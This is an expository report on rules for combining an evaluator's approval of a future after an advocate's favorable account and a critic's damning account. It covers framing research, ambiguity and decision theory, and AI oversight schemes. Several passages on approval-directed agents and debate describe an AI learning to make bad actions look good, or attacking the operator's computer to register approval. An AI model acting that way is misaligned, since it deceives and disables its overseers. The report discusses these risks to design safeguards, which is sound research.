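# Decision rules for combining approval under a favorable and a damning account of a future

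## Two accounts of one future and the verdicts they produce

The decision rules in this report combine two judgments of the same future, one based on a favorable account and one on a damning account, into a single decision. A future here is a possible course of events, such as the damming of a river valley or the result of a plan proposed by an AI system. The evaluator, who must approve or reject the future, cannot inspect it and relies on a description. Someone else writes that description, and what they include can decide the verdict.

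One remedy is to have an advocate write the most favorable account of the future and a critic write the most damning account of the same future. The evaluator states an approval after reading each, but this doesn't settle what to do when the two approvals differ.

### How a description can settle a verdict

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. A group of 152 read that one program would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The sure program was chosen by 72 percent. Another 155 students read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die for certain, while the other had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and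 a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent chose the sure program. If 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die, so both groups had the same options. The descriptions differed in their frame, a feature of how an option is presented that affects choice but not how good the option is.

"200 people will be saved" leaves out the 400 who will die, and "400 people will die" leaves out the 200 who will be saved. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, measured how much of the framing effect remains when nothing is left out, using 1,697 American adults and four scenarios (a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire). With the usual partial descriptions, participants chose the risky option 23.8 percent of the time when they read about gains and 47.5 percent of the time when they read about losses. When the descriptions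 gave both the good and bad sides of each option, the figures were 25.0 and 34.9 percent, so the difference shrank from about 24 percentage points to about 10. Omission seems to account for more than half of the effect, and wording for the rest. Earlier experiments had typically found no effect with complete descriptions, but they were small, and DeKay thinks the disagreement may be just sampling error.

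An advocate and a critic would shape their accounts of a future mainly by leaving things out. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, separates equivalency framing, where two descriptions state the same thing in different words, from emphasis framing, where each description highlights different considerations. For instance, government aid to the poor can be described as a humanitarian act or as an item of public spending. Changing one's mind between equivalent descriptions violates a basic principle of rational choice, but someone who does so between descriptions with different emphasis may have learned something. Different verdicts on the two accounts therefore don't prove that the evaluator is irrational.

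How much wording affects people varies a lot with the task. For problems modeled on the disease example, Kühberger puts the effect at about 0.6 standard deviations, comparable to raising the share of people who make a given choice from 36 to 64 percent. For persuasive messages that stress either the gains from acting or the losses from not acting, older meta-analyses found an effect of only about 0.1.

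### The evaluator's two numbers

The favorable verdict, U, is the evaluator's approval after the advocate's account, and the damning verdict, L, is the evaluator's approval after the critic's account. Both run from 0 to 100. The bar is the level of approval a future must reach to be accepted, and the gap is U − L.

It helps to write down what the describers are aiming for. Let v(f, d) be the approval that the evaluator gives to future f after reading account d, and let D be the set of accounts that the ground rules permit. With perfect describers,

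U(f) = the highest value of v(f, d) over all d in D,

L(f) = the lowest value of v(f, d) over all d in D.

The natural rule is that describers must write only accurate statements but may choose what to include, in what order and in which words. If they could invent facts, a critic could add a massacre to every future and an advocate could add a cure for cancer, and the two verdicts would be near 0 and 100 whatever the future was like.

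Real describers miss the extremes. The recorded U will tend to lie below the true maximum and the recorded L above the true minimum, so the recorded gap will usually be too small. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) shows how large the shortfall on the critic's side can be. People who evaluated deliberately misleading summaries spotted the planted flaw 27 percent of the time without help and 45 percent of the time when they saw eight critiques from a language model. That is a real improvement, and it still left more than half of the flaws unnoticed. (Critics have become much better since, so the size of the shortfall is probably out of date.)

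In practice, L can even exceed U if the advocate praises the future so heavily that the reader is put off. This would never happen with perfect describers, because the advocate would switch to a more sober account.

Either one person can read both accounts, or two similar people can read one each. With one reader, the first account may affect the response to the second, and with two, part of the gap may just be a difference between the people. Both framing experiments above compared separate groups, and DeKay cautions against assuming that such results hold for individuals.

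Four invented futures will serve as the running example, with the bar at 50:

| Future | Damning verdict (L) | Favorable verdict (U) | Gap (U − L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 65 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 95 | 55 |
| C | 52 | 90 | 38 |
| D | 30 | 45 | 15 |

A and D have similar gaps between their favorable and damning verdicts, but at very different levels of approval. B and C both have high approval under the favorable account and much lower approval under the damning one, where they differ by only 12 points.

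### Where the advocate and the critic come from

The pairing of a favorable and a damning account grew out of research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. *Approval directed agents*, by Paul Christiano, proposed a system that estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The system's choices therefore depend on the ratings, and a capable system might learn to make bad actions look good.

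Christiano's more detailed version, *Concrete approval-directed agents*, therefore includes a critic. A learning algorithm, A, proposes an action, and 99% of the time the system carries it out. In the remaining cases, a separate algorithm, B, may challenge the proposal. If B doesn't challenge it, the system acts and B receives no reward. If B does, a human operator investigates, with AI assistants helping to identify possible faults. The operator then gives each algorithm its own reward of +1 or −1, based on the quality of the proposal for A and on whether the challenge was appropriate for B.

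The hope was that A could not learn to find actions that are ineffective but "criticism-proof". Christiano said he was unsure whether this would hold for systems much more intelligent than their users. B might rebut an attempt to deceive the operator, but a rebuttal doesn't help against a threat or an attack on the operator's computer that registers approval before B can respond.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a symmetrical contest in which two AI agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which agent wins. In one example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge could reasonably change sides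 at every step. The proposal rests on the empirical claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which later experiments have examined.

Collecting separate verdicts on an advocate's and a critic's account differs from debate. A debate ends in one verdict, which doesn't show how far the judge's opinion moved along the way, whereas L and U preserve that information. Debaters also choose what to argue for, and they may argue for the same answer. Irving and colleagues count this as a strength because nobody is forced to lie. A fixed critic must write the most damning account even of an excellent future.

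No published paper appears to compare the possible rules for combining two verdicts of this kind. *Using arguments for making decisions* (Amgoud and Prade, 2012) is probably the closest formal work. It scores each decision twice, using knowledge of varying certainty and a ranked list of goals. The pessimistic score is high only if well-established knowledge proves that the decision will achieve the goals, including the minor ones. The optimistic score stays high unless there is a strong argument that the decision will defeat an important goal.

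Their example is whether to take an umbrella under a cloudy sky, for someone who dislikes carrying it but dislikes getting wet more. Taking the umbrella has equal optimistic and pessimistic scores because the person is certain to stay dry and have something to carry. Leaving it at home has a pessimistic score of zero. Its optimistic score rises as the inference from clouds to rain gets weaker, so the optimist's choice depends on how likely rain seems and how annoying the umbrella is.

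Amgoud and Prade build the pessimistic score from arguments for a decision and the optimistic score from arguments against it, because their pessimist wants proof that things will go well, while their optimist only needs there to be no proof that they will go badly. The arguments follow logically from a fixed body of knowledge, so the results do not carry over to an evaluator who responds to emphasis and wording.

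### Why the two verdicts differ

Suppose future B is the building of a dam in a river valley, and its verdict is 40 under the damning account and 95 under the favorable one. That gap of 55 could have at least three causes, which call for different responses.

The evaluator may be uncertain about what will happen. Nobody knows whether rainfall in the valley will hold up. The advocate emphasizes the projections in which it does and the reservoir stays full, and the critic those in which the turbines stand idle. A better study of the river would bring the verdicts closer together.

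The two accounts may instead reflect a known trade-off between goods. Everyone agrees that the dam will supply a city with cheap power and flood six villages. The advocate writes about the city and the critic about the villages. The evaluator has to decide how much the villages should count, and further research on the river will not help with that. Irving and colleagues describe a similar case in their vacation example, where a debater may argue that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare with confidence.

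The last possibility is that wording alone changes the verdict. Both accounts contain the same facts, but one describes the government as "resettling" four thousand people and the other describes it as "driving them out". This is the part of the framing effect that remained when DeKay gave people complete descriptions.

The gap combines all of this into one figure. A similar problem arises when language models are used as judges. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) considers a model that predicts how the opinions of a pool of human experts will divide. Its prediction for an item may be uncertain because the experts disagree or because the model lacks information about their views. The usual uncertainty score, the entropy of the predicted distribution, is exactly the sum of these two kinds of uncertainty, so ranking items by that score does not separate them.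 The paper uses existing expert labels to learn how far to trust the judge on each item. In a test on loaded dice, where the researchers knew the right answers, the judge's stated confidence did not predict its error. If human evaluators are similar, asking them how sure they feel will not reveal what causes a gap.

Varying the accounts looks more promising. One could first require both describers to cover the same list of facts, which removes differences due to omission. Both accounts could then stipulate the same outcome, for example that the rain holds up. Any part of the approval gap that disappears at this step came from uncertainty about the rain. The rest comes from a mixture of trade-off and wording, which a neutral rewrite of both accounts would help separate. The order of the steps may affect the answer, so this procedure can help identify the sources of the gap but can't measure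 their exact shares.

### Ambiguity and credal sets

Decision theory can already represent a prospect by a lower and an upper number, at least when the difficulty is uncertainty. Ambiguity is uncertainty for which no single probability distribution is justified. An evaluator facing it can use a credal set, which contains every distribution they regard as admissible. Each distribution gives an expected value for the prospect, and the lowest and highest of these are called the lower and upper expected values.

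Take the dam again. Suppose it is worth 90 if rainfall holds up and 20 if it does not, and let p be the probability that it holds up. The expected value is then

90p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 70p.

If the evidence justified p = 0.5, the dam's expected value would be 55. If the evidence supports only a range from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected value ranges from 20 + 70 × 0.3 = 41 to 20 + 70 × 0.7 = 69. The gap of 28 is the difference in value between the two outcomes (70) times the width of the probability range (0.4). The gap is zero if the evaluator knows the probability or if the outcomes are equally good. It is also zero if the evaluator knows what will happen and has settled what that is worth, however painful the trade-off between city and villages was.

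L and U come from describers with an interest in the verdict, while the credal set behind lower and upper expected values comes from the evaluator's beliefs. This is the main obstacle to treating L and U as lower and upper expected values and applying the large body of theory about them. A more eloquent critic will probably lower L even if the river and the evidence about it stay the same. More evidence usually narrows the range of expected values by letting a decision-maker discard some distributions, whereas more work by the advocate and the critic usually widens the gap between L and U. How hard they work also depends on what the decision rule rewards.

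Bounds from a credal set, unlike verdicts, also have to be consistent with one another. Suppose the reverse of the dam is a prospect worth 100 minus whatever the dam is worth. If the dam's lower expected value is 41, the reverse's upper expected value must be 59, because the same distribution produces both numbers. With verdicts, a critic might bring approval of the dam down to 41, and an advocate for leaving the valley alone might then get 80 from the same evaluator, or 45, depending on what each chose to write about.

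## Requiring approval under both accounts

The obvious way to use two verdicts is to insist on both. Given a bar b, the evaluator accepts a future only if

L ≥ b and U ≥ b.

For a single yes-or-no decision, the condition on U usually makes no difference. If L ≤ U and L reaches the bar, U reaches it too, so the same futures pass as under the test L ≥ b alone. With the bar at 50, A (55 and 65) and C (52 and 90) pass. B fails because its damning verdict is 40, even though its favorable verdict, 95, is the highest of the four. D fails under both accounts. As long as the favorable verdict is at least as high as the damning one, "approved under both accounts" is no stronger an endorsement than "approved under the damning account", although it sounds stronger.

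This assumes the same bar for both verdicts. If the evaluator required L ≥ 40 and U ≥ 80, B and C would pass and A would fail, because its advocate could not get it above 65. Someone who wants a real upside and can accept some harsh criticism might set the bars that way.

### When the favorable account backfires

If both accounts have the same approval threshold, the condition on U matters only when approval is lower after the advocate's account than after the critic's. Suppose a fifth future, E, scores 58 after the critic's account and 44 after the advocate's, because the advocate promised so much that the reader stopped believing any of it. E passes the damning-only test but fails if the evaluator requires approval under both accounts.

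Rejecting a future because its advocate writes badly can be fair, since L is supposed to be the lowest approval that any permitted account would produce, and the advocate's account is permitted. It produced 44, so the true minimum is at most 44, and the critic failed to find it. In general, the smaller of the two recorded verdicts is at least as close to the true minimum as the critic's verdict is. An evaluator who wants to go by the damning account alone therefore still has a reason to check the favorable verdict.

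That argument leaves out noise in the verdicts. Suppose a reader's verdict on an acceptable future falls below the bar by chance 40 percent of the time, whichever account they read. The future passes one test 60 percent of the time but two independent tests only 36 percent. This is a serious problem when both verdicts are likely to land near the bar, but a trivial one for C, whose favorable verdict is 40 points above it. Sending an overdone account back to the advocate for a more sober draft would often be simpler.

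### Agreement across frames

The favorable verdict matters much more when an evaluator compares two futures. A scores 3 points higher than C under the damning account and 25 points lower under the favorable one. An evaluator using L alone would choose A. If a future must score higher under both accounts to count as better, A and C cannot be ranked.

Economists have studied the same requirement for choices that depend on framing. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe a choice situation as a set of options together with an "ancillary condition", such as the order of the options or which one is labeled the default. An ancillary condition is roughly what the previous section called a frame. An option x is *unambiguously chosen* over y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame.

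To tell a frame from a feature of the options, they imagine handing the decision to a planner. Features stay the same when the planner decides. A person choosing between a red car and a green one cares about the color, which doesn't change if a planner chooses for them, and a dam floods six villages no matter who approves it. Conditions that belong to the act of choosing, such as the brochure one evaluator happened to read, no longer apply when somebody else decides.

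P* has a simple form when behavior within each frame is consistent. Suppose that every set of options can occur under every frame, and that under frame d the person chooses whatever maximizes a function u_d. Bernheim and Rangel prove that

x P* y exactly when u_d(x) > u_d(y) for every frame d.

If we use approval as u_d and the only two frames are "described by the critic" and "described by the advocate", this becomes L(x) > L(y) and U(x) > U(y). A, B and C each rank above D but are unranked relative to each other.

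The match isn't perfect, because the critic of a dam and the critic of a solar farm write about different things, so "described by the critic" is only loosely one frame. A critic may also give the evaluator new information, which a planner should not ignore as if it were a matter of presentation. If the critic's account contains facts that the advocate left out, requiring approval under both accounts means that a project can be rejected because of a judgment made without those facts.

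Two properties support using P* when choices conflict. First, it never runs in a circle, so any finite set of options contains at least one that nothing else beats. Second, if the person picks x from a set under some frame, no other option in the set ranks above x. Bernheim and Rangel show that P* ranks every pair that any other relation with the second property ranks, and more. In a later paper, Bernheim shows that P* is the only relation that has both properties and also ranks x above y whenever the person never chooses y with x available.

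P* need not be transitive. Suppose a person picks a from {a, b}, b from {b, c}, c from {a, c}, and a from all three. Then a ranks above b and b above c, but a and c are unranked, because the person chooses each at least once when the other is available.

### Too few rankings, and some wrong ones

Requiring agreement between the two accounts leaves many pairs of options unranked. Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describe the criterion as uninformative for a wide range of policy problems. They cite Benkert and Netzer's work on nudges, which are attempts to improve people's choices by changing the frame.

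Benkert and Netzer (2015), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, ask when a planner could learn from someone's choices which frame serves that person best. The planner knows how the person makes decisions, including the mistakes, but not what the person wants. In one of their examples, the person's true ranking of four options is c, a, b, d. Either of the top two is good enough for this person, who takes whichever comes first, so they pick a from an alphabetical list but c if it is listed before a. Because the order (the frame here) entirely determines the choice between a and c, the planner can't learn from any number of choices which is better and should be listed first. Benkert and Netzer call this property frame cancellation. When a decision procedure has it, the planner can never show that one frame is worse than another, however rich the data. Always accepting the default is another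 such procedure.

An evaluator who approves of whatever an account praises and disapproves of whatever it attacks would pose the same problem. More accounts would produce more conflicting verdicts but no ranking.

More observation does help in another of their examples. A search engine shows two of four options on its first page and the other two on its second. The person looks at the second page only if nothing on the first is available. When a and b are on the first page, the person's choices reveal a preference for a over b and for c over d. When a and d are on the first page, the choices reveal a preference for a over d and for c over b. The planner can conclude that a and c are the best two and should share the first page, without knowing which is better.

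P* ranks no options in this example if choices from all first pages count. For any two options x and y, some first page contains y but not x, and the person picks y from it even though x is available on page two. The same holds with x and y swapped. A planner who knows how the person searches can draw conclusions that the choices alone do not support.

The search engine can also lead P* to a wrong answer. Suppose its first page always shows a and b. The person then picks b over c every time, so b P* c, even though the person prefers c. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) raises this objection, also using a search engine as an illustration, and gives an example in which Bernheim and Rangel's criterion reverses the person's actual preference. The paper's own method assumes that removing an option the person hasn't noticed doesn't change which options they notice. So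 if someone picks x, and removing y changes that choice, they must have noticed y and therefore prefer x to y.

Both describers of the dam might write about the valley but not mention that a gas plant would supply the same power without flooding anything. An evaluator who would prefer the gas plant could then give the dam high approval under both accounts. A critic has good reason to bring up a better alternative, so the ground rules should allow it. Allowing it won't always be enough, since readers in OpenAI's experiment still missed more than half of the planted flaws after seeing eight critiques.

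Verdicts alone may not reveal that this has happened. *Limited attention and models of choice* (Carpentiere and Petralia, 2025) shows that many models of choice are equivalent to special cases of limited attention, so the same choices may come from someone who considered an option and rejected it or from someone who never noticed it.

### How defenders of the relation reply

Bernheim replies to the complaint about missing rankings that they reflect the limits of what anyone knows, and that admitting this is honest. In his example, a man has two football tickets, and the lowest price he would accept for them varies with the frame but always falls between $50 and $60. Using the tickets is therefore worth somewhere in that range to him. An economist can say that it's worth more than $40 and less than $70, but should not try to pick a number between $50 and $60.

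The ambiguity may also matter less than one would expect. Bernheim describes a study he wrote with two colleagues on default contribution rates in American retirement plans. Workers acted as if opting out of the default were extremely costly, while most explanations of this behavior imply that the cost would look very small under some other frame. Yet the best default depended surprisingly little on which frame one trusts, because only the workers who opt out bear the cost, and for them it is low.

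He addresses the problem of overlooked options by removing mistaken choices before looking for agreement. He calls a choice mistaken if the person misread the available options or their consequences and would otherwise choose something else. Failing to notice some of the options counts as a misreading. In the search example, removing every choice in which the person missed an option on page two leaves only comparisons within a single page, and with enough different pages these recover the whole ranking.

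Choosing differently under two frames is not enough to show that one of the choices was a mistake. Bernheim compares an investment of $10 that earns 6 percent a day for 15 days, compounded daily, with a promise of $24 in 15 days. They are the same asset up to rounding (10 × 1.06¹⁵ ≈ 23.97), yet someone might pay different prices for them. The description with compound interest is the most likely source of any mistake, but Bernheim would discard the price given under it only if the person also failed a test on compound interest.

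The evaluator's verdicts could go through a similar check. After each account, somebody asks the evaluator how many villages the dam floods and how much power it supplies, and sets aside the verdict if the evaluator gets this wrong. But whoever decides what counts as a misunderstanding can use the check to discard inconvenient damning verdicts. The questions should therefore be factual, and the describers should agree on them before anyone reads the accounts.

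Naik and Reck instead state assumptions under which agreement across frames reveals a person's true preference. They assume that the person's choices are consistent within each frame, which mainly excludes inattention, and that the person chooses according to their true preferences under at least one frame, which the planner may not be able to identify. A person who chooses x over y under every frame must therefore truly prefer x. Naik and Reck rank the remaining pairs by weighting the frames or by using maximin.

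Their argument is harder to apply to an advocate and a critic. An evaluator probably judges best under a balanced account, rather than the most favorable or the most damning one, but nobody has recorded a verdict under a balanced account. So it matters whether an evaluator who reaches the same verdict under both extremes would also reach it under an account in between.

It does if the accounts only shift the weight on some consideration. Bernheim and Rangel work through a case where a person values amounts y and z of two goods at

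u(y) + d × v(z),

and an irrelevant cue, such as a number the person has just seen, moves d between a lowest and a highest value. To find out whether one bundle beats another for every d, it is enough to check the lowest and the highest, because the difference between the two bundles changes linearly with d.

For the dam, let the evaluator's approval be the benefit to the city minus d times the harm to the villages. The advocate lowers d to 0.5 and the critic raises it to 2. Suppose the original design scores 90 − 20d and a redesign that spares some of the villages scores 88 − 12d. The redesign wins by 82 to 80 when d = 0.5 and by 64 to 50 when d = 2. Its lead is 8d − 2, so it also wins under any account that puts d between those values.

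This reasoning fails if an account does something other than change a weight. For example, a critic who reveals that the dam sits on a geological fault gives the reader a new fact rather than making them care more about the villages. The reasoning also fails if the two critics differ in skill, so that one raises d to 2 for the original design and the other raises it only to 1.5 for the redesign. The comparison means little unless the people describing the futures have similar ability.

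### Three ways to compare two ranges

Similar questions arise when each option has a range of values because of ambiguity rather than framing. Let K be a credal set, and let E_p(f) be the expected value of option f under a distribution p in K. Economists have proposed several orders for ranking f against another option g without choosing a single p.

Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, propose the *hope-and-prepare* order. It ranks f at least as high as g when f has at least as good a worst case and at least as good a best case:

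min E_p(f) ≥ min E_p(g) and max E_p(f) ≥ max E_p(g),

where each minimum and maximum runs over all p in K.

*Bewley's order*, named after the economist who proposed it, requires f to do at least as well as g under each distribution separately:

E_p(f) ≥ E_p(g) for every p in K.

The *twofold* order comes from Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2022), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*. It ranks f above g only when the worst case of f beats the best case of g:

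min E_p(f) > max E_p(g).

All three orders apply nearly the same test when g is certain to be worth b. The worst and best cases of g are then both b, so each order requires only that the lowest expected value of f be at least b (or greater than b, in the twofold order). A fixed bar has a certain value in this sense, so for a single decision, requiring approval under both accounts adds nothing to requiring it under the damning account alone.

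The orders can give different results once the alternative has a range of its own. Leaving the valley alone also has critics, who might write about the coal that the city will go on burning. Suppose the status quo gets a damning verdict of 35 and a favorable one of 60. A, B and C all beat it under both accounts, even though B failed against the fixed bar of 50. None of them beats it in the twofold sense, because their highest damning verdict is 55, below the status quo's favorable verdict of 60. Replacing a fixed bar with a described status quo can therefore make approval easier or harder, depending on the order.

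On a shared credal set, the twofold order is the most cautious, followed by the Bewley order and then hope-and-prepare. If the worst case of f beats the best case of g, then f does better than g under every distribution, because f always gets at least its worst case and g at most its best. So any twofold ranking is also a Bewley ranking. If f does at least as well as g under every distribution, then it does so under the distribution where f does worst, so the worst case of g is no better than that of f. It also does so under the distribution where g does best, so the best case of f is at least as good as that of g. Any Bewley ranking is therefore also a hope-and-prepare ranking.

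Neither step works in reverse. Take two scenarios, let K contain every probability distribution over them, and write each option as a pair of values, one per scenario. Let f = (45, 85) and g = (80, 40). The expected value of f ranges from 45 to 85 and that of g from 40 to 80, so f ranks higher under hope-and-prepare. But g is better by 35 points in the first scenario and f is better by 45 in the second, so Bewley's order doesn't rank them. If p is the probability of the first scenario, f has the higher expected value only when 85 − 40p > 40 + 40p, or p is below about 0.56.

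Swapping the two values of f gives h = (85, 45). h is 5 points better than g in each scenario, so it ranks above g in Bewley's order. Its range is still 45 to 85, so hope-and-prepare, which depends only on the ranges, treats h the same as f. Although h is better than g in both scenarios, the twofold order leaves them unranked because h's lower value, 45, is well below g's higher value, 80.

| Comparison | Hope-and-prepare | Bewley | Twofold |
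|---|---|---|---|
| f = (45, 85) and g = (80, 40) | f higher | No ranking | No ranking |
| h = (85, 45) and g = (80, 40) | h higher | h higher | No ranking |
| A (55 to 65) and D (30 to 45) | A higher | A higher | A higher |
| B (40 to 95) and D (30 to 45) | B higher | Depends on the scenarios | No ranking |

The last two rows treat the damning and favorable verdicts as the lowest and highest expected values on a shared credal set. In the twofold order, C ranks above D, as A does, because its damning verdict of 52 is higher than D's favorable verdict of 45. B does not rank above D because its damning verdict is only 40.

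The disagreement about B and D comes from different views of how much evidence a ranking needs. Under the twofold order, two options have no ranking if some sure value is unranked against both. A sure 42 lies inside the ranges of both B and D, so B and D stay unranked. Bardier and colleagues assume that two pieces of evidence pointing the same way are enough. A sure 60 has no ranking against B but beats D, and a sure 35 has no ranking against D but loses to B. Both facts favor B, so they rank B higher.

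They defend this leniency with the example of young basketball players entering the professional draft, whom commentators rate by a "ceiling" and a "floor". If ranking one player above another required the first player's floor to be above the second's ceiling, or the first player to be better in every scenario, perhaps only a once-in-a-generation talent would stand out, and in an ordinary year nobody would rank above anybody. That is a fair point about usefulness, but ranking f = (45, 85) above g = (80, 40) is still risky, because anyone who thinks the first scenario is likely should want g.

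Echenique and colleagues intend the twofold order for people who know roughly how well or badly an option can turn out, but can't trace which circumstances lead to which result. They point out that the ancient Romans added wine to water for sanitary reasons without knowing about microorganisms. An evaluator with two verdicts per future is in much the same position. She can't tell from L and U whether the critics of two dams were both worried about drought, or one about drought and the other about floods. Bewley's order needs that information, so nobody can apply it to the verdicts alone. To use it, the describers would have to write separate accounts of both futures for each scenario, such as one pair for adequate rain and another for drought.

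However cautious the order, the outcome depends on how the evaluator treats unranked pairs. Echenique and colleagues take the lack of a ranking as a reason to keep the status quo. An evaluator who instead treats unranked futures as equally good can move from A to B and then from B to D, because the twofold order ranks neither pair. The evaluator ends up with D, which ranks below A.

### Choosing from more than two futures

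When there are several futures to choose from, each order gives a way to discard the bad ones. *Interval dominance* uses the twofold comparison and discards a future if its best case is worse than another future's worst case. *Maximality* uses the strict form of Bewley's comparison and discards a future if some other future has a higher expected value under every distribution in K.

In the running example, again treating the verdicts as bounds from a shared credal set, both rules discard D and keep A, B and C. They discard D because A's worst case is better than D's best case. They keep the other three because every Bewley ranking is also a hope-and-prepare ranking, and hope-and-prepare doesn't rank A, B and C against one another. The verdicts are enough to apply maximality in this example, but they wouldn't be if B and D were the only options, because the result would then depend on the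 scenarios.

*E-admissibility* is stricter. It keeps an option only if at least one distribution in K makes it the best available. It is equivalent to maximality when there are two options but can discard more when there are three, because different rivals may beat an option under different distributions.

Suppose a region can build one of three projects. A large dam is worth 100 if the rain holds up and 0 if it doesn't, a desalination plant is worth 0 if the rain holds up and 100 if it doesn't, and a small dam is worth 40 either way. Let K contain every probability p that the rain holds up. The large dam has an expected value of 100p, so it beats the small dam when p is above 0.4. The desalination plant has an expected value of 100(1 − p), so it beats the small dam when p is below 0.6. Neither project beats the small dam for every p in K, so the small dam is permissible under maximality.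 But for each p, at least one of the two beats it, so it is not E-admissible.

Discarding the small dam makes some sense, because tossing a coin between the large dam and the desalination plant has an expected value of 50 whatever the chance of rain, compared with the small dam's 40. A region that can't risk ending up with nothing might still prefer the small dam, and an evaluator who goes by worst cases would choose it.

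## Deciding by the damning account alone

An evaluator who goes by the critic's account alone ranks futures by L. In the running example the order is A, C, B, D. This rule ranks every pair of futures, whereas requiring both accounts to agree left some pairs unranked. It is a form of *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst evaluation is highest.

### From Wald to maxmin expected utility

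In 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald called it generally reasonable to minimize the largest expected loss when an experimenter has no prior probabilities to work with. This is the same as maximizing the smallest expected utility. (Minimax regret, which compares each result with the best one available in hindsight, is a different rule.)

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) worked out which principles of choice lead to Wald's rule. They begin with a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B holds 100 balls, each black or red, in unknown proportion. A correct bet on the color of a ball drawn from either urn pays $100. People are typically indifferent between the two colors in either urn, but they would rather bet on urn A. No single probability of drawing black from urn B explains this. Preferring to bet on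 black from A rather than B implies that the chance of black in B is below one half, and the same preference for red implies the same for red, but the two chances must add up to one.

The choices make sense if the person has a credal set K and values each option f at its lowest expected value:

V(f) = min E_p(f), over all p in K.

Suppose winning is worth 100 and K contains every chance of black in urn B from 0.3 to 0.7. A bet on either color from urn B is then worth 30, and a bet on urn A is worth 50. This rule, called *maxmin expected utility*, is usually milder than judging an option by its worst outcome. The dam from the earlier example is worth 20 if the rain fails, but its lowest expected value is 41, because nobody thinks the rain is certain to fail.

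Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person's preferences follow this formula exactly when they satisfy five axioms. Three are standard: the person ranks all options consistently, prefers an option that is better in every circumstance, and doesn't reverse a strict preference because of a sufficiently small change in the odds. The formula's form comes mostly from the other two.

*Certainty independence* says that if you prefer f to g, you should still prefer f when a coin toss may replace either option with the same sure amount. The standard independence axiom requires this for mixtures with any third option, and ambiguity gives people a good reason to violate it. Suppose a region's planners have no idea how much it will rain. They may regard a large dam and a desalination plant as equally good if each is worth 100 in the weather where the other is worth 0. Now mix each option half and half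 with the dam. The dam is unchanged, but the plant becomes a coin toss with an expected value of 50 in either kind of weather. The planners can reasonably prefer the coin toss because it removes all the ambiguity. Mixing with a sure amount, such as 40, never hedges one option more than the other, so certainty independence is much harder to reject.

The second axiom, *uncertainty aversion*, is a preference for hedging. If two options are equally good, a mixture of them must be at least as good as either.

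Hedging doesn't automatically improve the verdict. Suppose the region builds a half-size dam and a half-size plant. If the critic must describe a single course of events, the weather can be bad for the dam or for the plant but not for both, and the worst case rises from 0 to 50. But a critic who may list every risk can warn of both a drought and an idle plant. A reader who adds up the warnings might approve of the combination less than of either project alone. To bring L closer to maxmin expected utility, the ground rules should require the critic to describe one consistent course of events.

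### Maximin as unanimity plus caution

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, derive the same formula from two rankings held by one person. The first contains only preferences she could convince others are right. It is often incomplete, and they model it with Bewley's order, which ranks two options only when their expected utilities fall in the same order under every distribution in K. The second is the complete ranking she uses when she has to decide. Others may disagree with it but cannot convince her that it is wrong.

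Two conditions connect the rankings. *Consistency* requires that if she can prove f is at least as good as g, she also treats f as at least as good when deciding. *Caution* requires that she treat a sure option as at least as good as an uncertain one unless she can prove that the uncertain one is at least as good. With both conditions and some standard axioms, the second ranking must be maxmin expected utility on the same credal set. The preference for hedging then follows without its own axiom.

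The argument is short if we assume *default to certainty*, a slightly stronger condition under which the person strictly prefers the sure option whenever she lacks a proof. Suppose she considers the dam exactly as good as some sure amount s. The dam's expected value ranges from 41 to 69.

- If s were 45, she could not prove that the dam is at least as good, because it is worth only 41 when the chance of rain is 0.3. She would then strictly prefer the sure 45, so the dam and 45 could not be equally good.
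- If s were 38, she could prove that the dam is at least as good as a sure 41. By consistency the dam would be at least as good as 41, and so better than 38.

The same reasoning rules out every other value above or below 41, so s must be 41.

This is encouraging for an evaluator with two verdicts, because the argument compares the dam only with sure amounts and so doesn't need the scenario-by-scenario information that Bewley's order uses and verdicts don't provide. Echenique and colleagues show that the derivation can start equally well from their twofold order, which uses only each option's worst and best cases. An evaluator who goes by L can therefore defend it as a way to complete a partial ranking while placing the burden of proof on whatever is uncertain.

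That defense depends on the caution condition. Gilboa and colleagues treat consistency as essential to their interpretation, but they call caution a much more demanding assumption and mention weaker versions of it. Without caution, the person may decide using only part of the original credal set. If she keeps chances of rain from 0.4 to 0.6, the dam is worth 48. If she accepts full independence, the set shrinks to a single distribution, and the dam is worth 55 if that distribution puts the chance of rain at 0.5.

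Descriptions can similarly be restricted by limiting what the critic may write, for instance to rainfall forecasts that a hydrologist would defend. Someone has to decide where to set the limit. Gilboa and colleagues make a similar point about evidence, comparing the choice of what counts as "hard evidence" to the choice of a significance level for a statistical test.

### Harsanyi's objection

Choosing A over C gains the evaluator 3 points under the damning account and loses 25 under the favorable one. A 3-point difference could easily be noise in a single reader's verdict. C would score higher if the favorable verdict had even 11 percent of the weight.

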